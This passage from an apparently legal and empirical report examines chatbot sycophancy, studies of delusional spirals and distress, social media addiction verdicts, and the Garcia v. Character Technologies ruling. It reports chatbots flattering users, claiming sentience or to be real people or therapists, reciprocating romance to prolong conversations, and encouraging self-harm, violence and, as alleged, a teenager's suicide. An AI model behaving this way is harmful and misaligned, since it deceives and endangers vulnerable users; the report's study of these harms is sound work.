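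These outcomes are all attitudes and intentions that the researchers measured right after a single exchange, and courts do not award damages for a missed apology. The experiments on emotional pressure at goodbye have the same limit. It would be unethical to test whether flattery can cause psychosis, so evidence on the most serious harms must come from sources other than experiments.

### Why users' preferences keep sycophancy going

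Participants liked the chatbot that had made them less willing to apologise. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

This preference can make a chatbot more sycophantic if the company trains it on thumbs-up clicks or picks the version with more return visits. In a letter quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals". Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to correct this, since a developer that made its chatbot more candid could lose users to one that did not.

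The commercial incentive may be smaller than these ratings imply. People who say they would return to a chatbot might not do so. The alternative was also a chatbot that called the participant's conduct unacceptable, and one that criticised people kindly might lose much less goodwill.

Users are poorly placed to correct for sycophancy. Participants called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. In the second experiment, those who thought the adviser was more objective were also more affected by its agreement. This could help a plaintiff under the consumer-expectations test, because people who ask for an outside opinion expect to get one and may not notice when a chatbot is only agreeing with them.

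### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Longer studies have looked at loneliness and dependence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text chat, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to one of three tasks: personal conversations, practical ones or no set topic. This made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

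*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effect of the randomly assigned voice or task on any of the four outcomes. Phang and colleagues had associated voice with less loneliness and less dependence among people who used ChatGPT for equal amounts of time. But a chatbot's design can influence how long people use it, and the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set task. Comparing only people with equal use hides any harm that a design causes by making people use the chatbot for longer. It also loses part of the protection against bias that randomisation provides.

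The worrying results come from non-randomised comparisons. Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, had less contact with other people, and reported more dependence and problematic use, whichever version they had. Heavy use may have caused this, but it is equally possible that people who were becoming lonelier turned to the chatbot more, or that something else, such as losing a job, left them with more free time and less company. Participants who were lonelier at the start did have more emotional conversations with ChatGPT.

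On average, participants ended the month less lonely but socialising less. Since everyone used ChatGPT, the trial cannot show what would have happened without it. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed. The trial also did not vary sycophancy, since a chatbot with either an engaging or a neutral voice can disagree with someone or endorse a bad plan.

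Phang and colleagues also examined ordinary use of ChatGPT's voice mode. They ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations, looking for signs of emotional use such as pet names or requests for emotional support, and received 4,076 survey responses. Most users rarely or never showed such signs, but a small number of the roughly 6,000 heavy users showed them in more than half of their conversations. Among heavy users followed for up to three months, emotional use mostly stayed level or declined, though it rose in a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the model or events in those users' lives had caused the rise.

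Other trials have found no harm, or some benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), the 21-day trial that compared an AI companion with word games, found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had affected their relationships more, but the researchers did not assign that perception at random. In another trial, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a chatbot built for therapy, and their symptoms fell significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. That chatbot differs from ChatGPT and companion apps, but its results still count against any claim that emotional conversation with a machine is harmful in itself.

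Trials of this size provide little evidence about rare events. If ChatGPT triggered a psychotic episode in one user in a thousand, the expected number of cases among 981 participants would be about one, which would hardly change the group averages.

### Chat logs from 19 people with delusions

Researchers can study rare harms by starting with people who have already suffered them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chatbot conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot or whose families had. Some answered a public survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, and journalists referred a few. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could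 identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

Five of the researchers read samples from the logs, and the team drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. The codes cover sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, mental health, and talk of suicide or violence. A Gemini 3 model then labelled every message, with the three before it as context. In a sample of 560 judgments, its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators 77.9% of the time, though agreement on some codes was very poor. Because suicidal and violent thoughts are sensitive subjects, two researchers also checked every message the model had marked as expressing them. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 marked for violent thoughts.

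Sycophancy was the most common behaviour. Moore and colleagues put its share of chatbot messages at more than 80% in one place and, averaging across participants, at more than 70% in another. Both figures use a broad definition that includes replies that merely summarise what the user has said. Such replies made up 36.3% of chatbot messages, and a good counsellor would also give them. A more informative figure is the 37.5% of chatbot messages that attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. One user's log includes a plan to found a church, and about half of the logs contain pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light.

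Attachment was associated with longer conversations. The researchers used each message to predict how many more would follow, controlling for its position in the conversation. On average, more than twice as many messages followed a romantic message from the user or the chatbot as followed other messages. Claims of sentience by the chatbot also predicted longer conversations. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within its next few messages.

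Romantic replies may keep people talking, but a person who has fallen in love with a chatbot is likely to write to it at length whatever it says. Moore and colleagues say that their results are correlations and call for studies that can establish causes. An experiment that randomly limited romantic replies on a companion app would directly test whether those replies prolong conversations.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When they expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

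None of these percentages can tell us how common delusions are among chatbot users in general. The researchers recruited people because they had come to harm and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so delusions appear in every log by design. Dividing 19 by the number of ChatGPT users would not give the rate of such delusions either, because nobody knows how many similar people never heard of the study. The sample also has no comparison group. If chatbots flatter healthy users in 80% of their messages too, the amount of flattery cannot explain why these 19 people became deluded and others did not. Comparing their logs with those of similar users who stayed well would help to explain the difference.

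Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large sample of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful. These cases came from doctors instead of volunteers, so they depend less on who chose to come forward. But a doctor's note that a patient's delusions involved ChatGPT does not establish that ChatGPT started them. Delusions have long involved the technology of the day, and a 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them.

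### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Only the companies can count signs of distress across all their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for an average week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted some of these estimates into numbers of people, using OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users. The number for attachment can be calculated the same way.

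| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. OpenAI also warns that its system produces false positives, which matter a great deal when counting something rare. Suppose that 5 in every 10,000 users are planning suicide, and that the system detects 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would flag 14 or 15 people in 10,000, close to the published 0.15%, and about two-thirds of them would be false alarms. The system probably also misses some people, since people often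 use euphemisms for suicide.

Even an exact count of ChatGPT users with psychosis or suicidal thoughts would not measure the harm ChatGPT causes. Any product with 800 million users would have many such people among them, and some turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to know how many would have been in the same state without it.

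OpenAI published the estimates with an update to GPT-5. Clinicians compared the updated model's answers in difficult conversations with those GPT-4o gave, and judged that undesirable answers had fallen by 39% for psychosis and similar conditions, 52% for suicide and self-harm, and 42% for emotional reliance. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. On OpenAI's own automated test of emotional reliance, the updated model met the company's standards 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the mid-August version of GPT-5. A plaintiff could cite these results as evidence that a safer design was feasible, since the company made the change in little more than two months. However, the evaluations measured the quality of the model's answers, not whether fewer users came to harm.

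### General and specific causation

In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, lawyers usually ask two questions about causation. The first, general causation, is whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm. The second, specific causation, is whether it caused this plaintiff's harm. A court might accept that a sedative can make people fall but still find that the plaintiff fell because a step was wet. Chatbot cases may not follow exactly the same rules, but plaintiffs effectively face both questions.

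Cheng and colleagues provide the firmest evidence on general causation, because they randomised what people read. Their findings support one step in a plaintiff's argument: agreement from a chatbot makes people surer of themselves and less inclined to consider someone else's view. An expert witness could argue that the same process, over months, hardens an odd idea into a delusion. The chat logs make this plausible because they record conversations over such periods, but they can't confirm it without a comparison. A defendant can cite the null result of the four-week trial, which is reasonable evidence that a change of voice matters little to the average user. It is poor evidence about rare reactions to flattery.

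Statistics on risk can also help with specific causation. If a product multiplies the risk of an illness by R, then in a simple model the share of ill users who would not have fallen ill without it is:

share due to the product = (R − 1) / R

If chatbot use raised the risk of psychosis by half, the relative risk, R, would be 1.5 and one-third of cases among users would be attributable to chatbot use, so any one plaintiff would probably have fallen ill anyway. If it tripled the risk, the share would be two-thirds. None of these studies estimates R for psychosis or suicide.

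Plaintiffs in chatbot cases have a dated record of the exposure, which people injured by a drug lack. A transcript can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised a false belief, whether the user had doubts, and how the chatbot responded to them. Moore and colleagues are studying whether the user or the chatbot tends to push such beliefs further, and their coding scheme could give an expert witness a consistent way to describe a log. But a transcript leaves out much of a person's life, including earlier illness, medication and what friends were saying, so causation is likely to be contested in the individual suicide cases. Under California's "substantial factor" rule, the chatbot need not have been the only cause.

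The companies may already hold better evidence on general causation than any outside researcher, because their A/B tests randomly assign real users to different versions. If OpenAI kept the conversations from its test of HH, the version it withdrew in April 2025, someone could use its current classifiers to compare signs of delusion or attachment between users of HH and users of the older model. The test may have been too small or too short to reveal rare harms, but it compared two versions that the company considered releasing, and plaintiffs could ask for the data in discovery.

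## The social media addiction trials over engagement design

Lawyers had been arguing for about two years that social media companies injured children through the design of their apps when the first chatbot suits reached court in 2024. They sued over features such as endless feeds and late-night notifications, not the posts children saw. Two judges let such claims proceed in 2023, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Chatbot plaintiffs have used the same approach, beginning with *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. It fits their claims imperfectly because the harm they allege usually comes from the chatbot's own words.

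### From content to features

Section 230 long made it hard to sue a website over harm to its users. In 2009, a California appeals court rejected claims by minors who had been sexually assaulted by men they met through MySpace, because the minors were in effect asking the company to control communication between its users. In 2019, a federal appeals court ruled against a mother whose son had died after buying heroin from someone on a networking site. The site's algorithm had recommended groups to him, but the court treated those recommendations as part of publishing other people's posts.

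*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) offered a way around the statute. Snapchat had a filter that recorded how fast a user was moving, and many users believed the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles per hour. Two boys died in a crash minutes after one of them used the filter. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let their parents sue, reasoning that Snap had a duty to design a reasonably safe product and could have met it without altering anything its users posted.

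Lawyers for children who were heavy users of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube then applied this reasoning to many features. They alleged that feeds never end, that notifications arrive when children should be asleep, and that apps release rewards such as "likes" unpredictably to keep users checking. They also alleged that the companies knew of the danger. According to their complaint in Los Angeles, Snap's research in 2018 found that over a third of users thought it very or extremely important to keep up a "streak" of daily messages. The plaintiffs proposed 22 alternative designs, including age checks, parental controls and limits on session length.

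### The Los Angeles ruling

The California cases went to Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), her October ruling on the companies' demurrer, she held that the platforms are not products. Strict liability developed because buyers of mass-produced goods had no dealings with the manufacturer and could not anticipate hidden dangers. She reasoned that a social media company, by contrast, deals directly with its users and adapts what each of them sees.

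Kuhl also thought that neither of California's design-defect tests would work for social media. Both assume that a product has a settled function, as a lawnmower does. A grandmother might use Facebook to see pictures of her grandchildren, while a business might use it to find customers, so jurors could not say what an ordinary user expects.

Kuhl's remaining reason was that the plaintiffs alleged the companies had deliberately sought the heavy use that harmed children. She saw no need for a doctrine designed for unforeseen defects, and preferred negligence, which examines a company's conduct. California law requires everyone to take ordinary care in managing their property. She compared the platforms to a scooter-rental company in a case where a pedestrian had tripped over a badly parked scooter and sued. The negligence claim went ahead, as did a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed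 what it knew.

On Section 230, Kuhl followed *Lemmon*. The plaintiffs alleged that the features were addictive regardless of which posts a child saw, so they were not suing the companies as publishers. The companies objected that other users' content keeps people on the apps. The objection is serious, since nobody would scroll through an empty feed, but Kuhl considered it a factual dispute that a jury could resolve later.

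California procedure also helped the plaintiffs. A judge cannot use a demurrer to remove part of a claim, so one viable theory of negligence saved the whole claim. Kuhl acknowledged that some allegations, such as those about posts promoting anorexia, might really concern content. She therefore did not decide which features the plaintiffs could sue over.

Kuhl answered the First Amendment defence by drawing on a 1991 case in which people fell ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit had distinguished the physical book, which may be a product, from the ideas in it, which are not. Using that court's example of a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets, Kuhl compared the platforms' design features to the paper and the users' posts to the sonnets.

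### The Oakland ruling

A month later, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the federal cases, which included hundreds of individual suits and over 140 actions on behalf of school districts. She criticised both sides in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2023) for their "all or nothing" arguments. The companies had claimed that Section 230 barred everything, while the plaintiffs had claimed that it barred nothing. She instead considered each alleged defect separately.

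She took the same approach to whether the platforms are products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a commentary on California law, explains that she declined to classify whole platforms and instead asked whether people use and distribute each function much as they do a tangible object. A parental control, for example, does a similar job to a child-resistant cap on a pill bottle. But the two judges were interpreting different states' laws. Gonzalez Rogers considered the strict-liability claims under New York law and the negligent-design claims under Georgia law.

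To apply Section 230, she asked whether a company could meet the alleged duty without changing what users had posted. Claims about age checks, parental controls and tools for limiting one's own use survived. The statute barred product claims about endless feeds, default time limits and engagement-based recommendations, because fixing them would change how much of other people's content the platforms published or which posts they showed.

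Section 230 protected the timing of notifications about other users' posts, but it did not cover the platforms' own messages, such as awards for frequent use. The First Amendment barred the claim over those messages because a remedy would restrict when and how often a company could speak. A company that writes its own messages can therefore lose Section 230 protection but still have First Amendment protection as a speaker.

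### The first jury verdict

The plaintiff in *K.G.M. v. Meta* was a 20-year-old woman whose lawyers called her Kaley. According to Fortune (2026), she testified that she had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from the age of nine, and that as a child she spent whole days on social media. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. Over about a month, jurors heard from Kaley, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri.

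Because of Kuhl's ruling on products, the jury considered only negligence. It had to decide whether the companies had designed or operated Instagram and YouTube carelessly, whether they had failed to warn of the dangers, and whether their negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. In 2023 Kuhl had dismissed the failure-to-warn claims, which the plaintiffs had based on product liability, but left open whether they could bring them as ordinary negligence claims.

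The jury deliberated for nine days, according to Yuan (2026), and found against both companies on 25 March. Good Morning America (2026) reported that the jury answered yes to every question about negligence and warnings, by ten votes to two. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case.

| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
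| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The jury awarded compensation for depression and anxiety, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The punitive award is better evidence of what jurors thought the companies knew, because carelessness alone would not have been enough to justify it. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) described the jury as deciding that the companies had set out to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing. The verdict concerns two companies and one plaintiff, and a finding of negligent design does not in itself establish which feature caused the harm.

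Google said it would appeal, arguing that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. An appeal could also test the rulings that allowed the trial. Long before the verdict, Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, strongly disagreed with both judges on Section 230 and wondered whether their decisions would survive (Goldman, 2024, *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”*). A trial verdict does not bind other courts, though the size of the award may influence settlement talks in the thousands of similar suits.

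### Meta's settlement with the states

State attorneys general had sued Meta separately in 2023, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data on children under 13. California relied on statutes about children's privacy, false advertising and unfair competition, so the states did not need to prove that Instagram is a product.

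Their trial began in federal court on 18 August 2026, and Meta agreed to settle eight days later. The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if rival platforms adopt similar protections. Counts of the states differ because others joined the 29 in settling. California's announcement describes a coalition of 51 attorneys general, including those of several territories.

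The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the new rules for users under 18:

- Use stops after two hours a day and between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
- Notifications stop by default at night and during school hours.
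- Meta may not show these users how many likes a post has received, or offer them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- They can choose a feed that no algorithm has personalised.

Meta must also do more to detect underage users, and an independent auditor will monitor compliance. Several of these measures resemble the safer designs that the Los Angeles plaintiffs had proposed. Meta agreed to some measures that a court might not have been able to impose in a private suit, since Gonzalez Rogers had held in 2023 that Section 230 barred private plaintiffs' product claims over the lack of default time limits.

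The settlement is useful evidence that such limits are feasible, but it does not decide any legal question. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, notes that the settlement also does not end the suits by individuals and school districts.

### Courts and scholars who disagree

In June 2024 Kuhl dismissed suits by school districts that also blamed the platforms' pursuit of engagement. But according to Tech Policy Press, in November 2024 Gonzalez Rogers largely refused to dismiss the districts' claims that the platforms were a public nuisance, except under the laws of four states.

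The injury requirement is another obstacle. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, the court dismissed addiction claims against an online betting company because the plaintiffs lacked the kind of injury the law required. Compulsive use alone may not be enough. Kuhl had noted that the plaintiffs before her alleged anorexia, attempted suicide and loss of sleep, not merely that they had been upset.

Courts applying California law still disagree about what counts as a product. In *Neville v. Snap*, parents alleged that Snapchat's design had helped dealers sell fentanyl to their children. The judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to decide the question on a demurrer. A federal court held, with little discussion, that Snapchat is not a product. Judges have also disagreed about whether Uber's app is a product.

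SCOCAblog argues that Kuhl confused a platform's output with its design. It compares an app to a hammer, which is a product whether someone uses it to build a house or hang a picture. The app's software is likewise identical for everyone, even though each person's feed is different. SCOCAblog also argues that companies which profit from a design are best placed to make it safer and to bear the cost of injuries. The hammer comparison works well for autoplay, which behaves the same way for every user, but is less convincing for a recommendation algorithm, where the alleged defect is the way the software adapts to a particular child.

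The companies' main objection, which they raised before Kuhl, is that the alleged injuries make no sense without the speech that the features deliver. The objection also applies to the other court's reasoning. If a girl develops an eating disorder after months of watching videos about dieting, it is hard to separate the effect of the endless feed from that of the videos. Kuhl's distinction between paper and sonnets was enough to defeat a demurrer, at which stage she had to accept the plaintiffs' account of causation. At trial, a plaintiff needs evidence that the feature itself contributed to the harm.

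### What carries over to chatbots

Section 230 is a weaker defence for a chatbot company than for a social network, because the company's own model writes the replies. Gonzalez Rogers noted in a footnote that a company displaying its own content gets no immunity.

The speech defence, however, is stronger in chatbot cases. Plaintiffs in the social media cases could argue that the feed was harmful whatever it contained, but someone who became deluded after a chatbot called them a prophet can hardly argue that the words did not matter.

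A plaintiff might reply that sycophancy is a general tendency that the company created before the conversation began. OpenAI's reward for thumbs-up clicks, for example, was not tied to any particular subject or opinion. On this view, the reward is part of the product's design, separate from the content of any reply. But the remedy would change what the chatbot writes, and a jury would have to read the replies to decide whether they caused harm.

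Kuhl discussed two older California cases with opposite outcomes. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the First Amendment barred a claim that song lyrics had incited a man to kill himself, because the song was not aimed at causing listeners' imminent suicide. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station was liable for a fatal crash during a contest in which listeners raced through city streets to win cash. A chatbot's reply is in some ways closer to the contest. It goes to one person, may respond to what that person has just said about their state of mind, and can urge them to act. But much of what a sycophantic chatbot writes is praise or agreement, with no instruction to do anything dangerous.

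Applied to chatbots, the two judges' reasoning suggests that some claims would face a much stronger speech defence than others:

| Subject of the claim | Likely strength of the speech defence |
|---|---|
| Missing age checks or parental controls | Weak, because the company can add them without changing any reply |
| No option for users to limit their own time | Weak, because users would decide how much to read |
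| Notifications that draw users back | Stronger, given the Oakland ruling on platforms' own messages |
| A reward signal that favours flattery | Disputed, because it is a design choice that works through words |
| The wording of one reply | Strong, unless it falls within an exception such as incitement |

Claims about safeguards are therefore legally safer, but they may be harder to connect to the injury. A parental control would not have helped Zane Shamblin, who was 23. Claims about flattery are closer to what families say went wrong, but they are more vulnerable to a First Amendment defense.

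*K.G.M.* also shows that a plaintiff can win without persuading a court that software is a product. The plaintiff must then prove that the company was careless, which makes internal messages and test results more important. Meta's and Chai's published papers on training for engagement would help prove this, but the evidence against OpenAI is less direct.

Kuhl's reason for preferring negligence may not apply to sycophancy. She thought strict liability was unnecessary because the social media companies had allegedly intended the behaviour that caused the harm. OpenAI says it did not intend its April 2025 update to flatter users. If that is true, the flattery resembles the hidden defects in mass-produced goods for which courts created strict liability. The lack of intent would then be both OpenAI's best defence to a negligence claim and a reason to treat its chatbot as a product.

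## Garcia v. Character Technologies and whether a chatbot is a product

The Los Angeles jury could find Meta and YouTube negligent without deciding whether their platforms were products. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, raised that question in a federal suit over the companion app Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let her sue under product-liability law for defects in the app, but not for the ideas its characters expressed. The parties settled before a jury heard the evidence or an appeals court reviewed the ruling, so it is still unclear whether sycophancy counts as a defect in the app or as part of the ideas its characters express.

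### The allegations

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida assumed that the facts alleged in the complaint were true, as judges do when ruling on a motion to dismiss. The case ended before a court could test those allegations.

According to the complaint, Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them, Daenerys Targaryen. He spent more time alone in his room, left the school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was the cause. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the Daenerys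 character he would come home to her. The chatbot urged him to do so, and he took his own life moments later.

Garcia objected both to what some characters had said to her son about sex and suicide and to how the company had built the app. The app did not confirm users' ages, and it gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and displayed the dots that usually show someone is typing. Many insisted, when asked, that they were real people, and some presented themselves as psychologists or therapists. Garcia also alleged that the company used Sewell's data to hold his attention and so collect more data for its models, which is in effect an allegation of engagement optimisation.

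The last exchange, as alleged, fits the definition of sycophancy well, though Conway does not list sycophancy among the defects. Sewell proposed something, and the character warmly agreed when the sensible response was to ask what he meant.

### Why the app counted as a product

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, argued that it provides a service. Florida's courts took their rule on strict liability from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, which gives examples of products (a car, a water heater, a chair) but does not define the term. When a new kind of case arises, the state's Supreme Court considers the purpose of strict liability and what other states have done.

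Courts have generally refused to treat words, images or ideas as products. A mother who said that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired the stabbing of her son lost on this ground, and another court declined to extend strict liability to the words and pictures in *Dungeons & Dragons*. Conway accepted this principle but found support for Garcia in cases about how apps work. In one, a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial court ruled in 2022 that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in it, not from any idea it expressed.

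Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. She held that it is a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She accepted that conversations with the characters may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that these conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

That last step is the weakest part of the ruling. Every harmful message on an app is possible only because of how someone built the app, so the reasoning could turn almost any complaint about content into one about design. It also does not address whether each defect contributed to the harm. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over, so a check that correctly identified Sewell as 14 would have protected him only if the company had also treated teenagers differently from adults. A jury would have had to consider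 such questions under causation.

Lawyers have nevertheless treated the order as a turning point. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a "switch in mindset from service to product" that is forcing courts to analyse claims against AI companies as they would other product cases. The Chambers practitioners' guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says the order confirms that courts are extending the design-based reasoning of the social media cases to standalone AI systems. But one trial judge's order can hardly confirm a trend, and Conway left open which of Garcia's allegations would still count as design claims after the evidence was presented.

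### Duty, warnings and the claim that failed

Garcia also sued for negligence, which required her to show that the company owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida law does not usually hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had taken custody of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia argued that the company's control over its app was enough, but cited no authority for this. Conway relied instead on a broader rule from a 1992 Florida case against a power company, under which anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk must take precautions if they can control that risk.

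The evidence of foreseeability in the complaint comes largely from Google, where Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built an earlier chatbot model called LaMDA. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees were concerned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to what such a model wrote. This concern was less specific than a prediction of suicide, but the Florida rule requires only that the defendant could foresee a general threat of harm.

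The company objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia had not said that she monitored her son's devices or read the warnings that come with software. Conway knew of no rule requiring a plaintiff to say so in a complaint, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known of its dangers. Eric Goldman, the law professor who had criticised the social media rulings, asks in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* whether a parent who did not use the app would ever have seen a warning in it. A company could warn parents directly, but it would have to know which users are children.

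The claim of deceptive business practices survived because Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real and that Sewell believed it. Goldman objects that such lines are part of the story, not marketing. The objection makes sense for an adult who has chosen to role-play, but less sense for a child who sincerely asks whether he is talking to a person.

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and did not allow Garcia to amend it. In Florida this claim requires outrageous conduct, which typically involves offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's contact with the characters was through a screen. The conduct was also directed at him and not at his mother, who was not present. Goldman finds this reason odd, since Garcia was suing on behalf of her son's estate as well as for herself. A user who survived could sue over conduct directed at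 them, but would still have to explain how text on a phone could be outrageous enough.

### Google as the maker of a component

Garcia also sued Google, although it had not released the app. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into a product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Google replied that Character.AI contained none of its components.

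Conway agreed that building the app with technology merely similar to LaMDA would not make Google a supplier. But the complaint also alleged that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips Google provided through its cloud service. She contrasted this with a case in which a company that designed seats with the carmaker Saturn did not count as a substantial participant. The allegation about the model is much stronger than the one about the chips. Her contrast is not persuasive for the chips, because designing a car's seats seems to involve a supplier more closely in the finished product than renting out computing power does.

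Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge, which Conway thought a jury could infer from Google's internal research on the dangers of its models. Goldman points out that Google may have believed it or Character Technologies had since dealt with those dangers. A judge could not consider evidence of this on a motion to dismiss.

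Goldman's larger worry is that anyone who supplies a language model for another company's chatbot could become strictly liable for any harm that results. Developers might then stop licensing their models and offer only their own products, which would leave fewer companies in the industry. Under the order, however, a supplier is liable only if its component is defective or if the supplier helped to integrate it. This rule matters for sycophancy, which often comes from the model's training. If a small companion app runs on a large developer's model, as Replika once ran on OpenAI's, the model may already be sycophantic when the app's owner receives it. The owner would then have good reason to blame the supplier, and the supplier might reply that the owner's instructions had made the model more agreeable.

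Shazeer and De Freitas, who were based elsewhere, objected that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia argued that the company was merely their alter ego. She alleged that they had founded it to get round Google's safety rules and had left behind "a shell of a company" when Google rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Conway did not decide the point. She gave Garcia time to gather evidence and let the founders renew their objection after 90 days.

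### Whether the output is speech

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Character Technologies based this defence on its users' right to receive speech rather than on any right of its own to speak. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, explains that this let the court avoid asking whether the chatbot or its makers were speaking. Goldman sees another advantage, because a company that never claims to be the publisher can deny being one if someone later sues it for defamation. But he thinks the approach gave up some of the strongest arguments, and he is uncomfortable with celebrating a listener's rights when the listener was a boy who allegedly became addicted and died.

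Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men the law barred from buying beer. The company still had to show that the characters' output is speech. It compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and the player's interaction with a virtual world, and that the company had not explained how a language model's output does the same.

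Conway found more guidance in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett reasoned that if a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts supporting a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human choice about what to say. She was less sure that this was true of an algorithm that shows users whatever it predicts they will like, or of an AI tool that itself determines which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the AI tool, and was "not prepared to hold" that it is speech "at this stage".

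She therefore left the question open, and Character Technologies could have raised its First Amendment defence again once both sides had gathered evidence. NetChoice, a technology trade group that supported an early appeal, overstated the order by describing it as a ruling that the First Amendment does not protect AI output.

### Objections and replies

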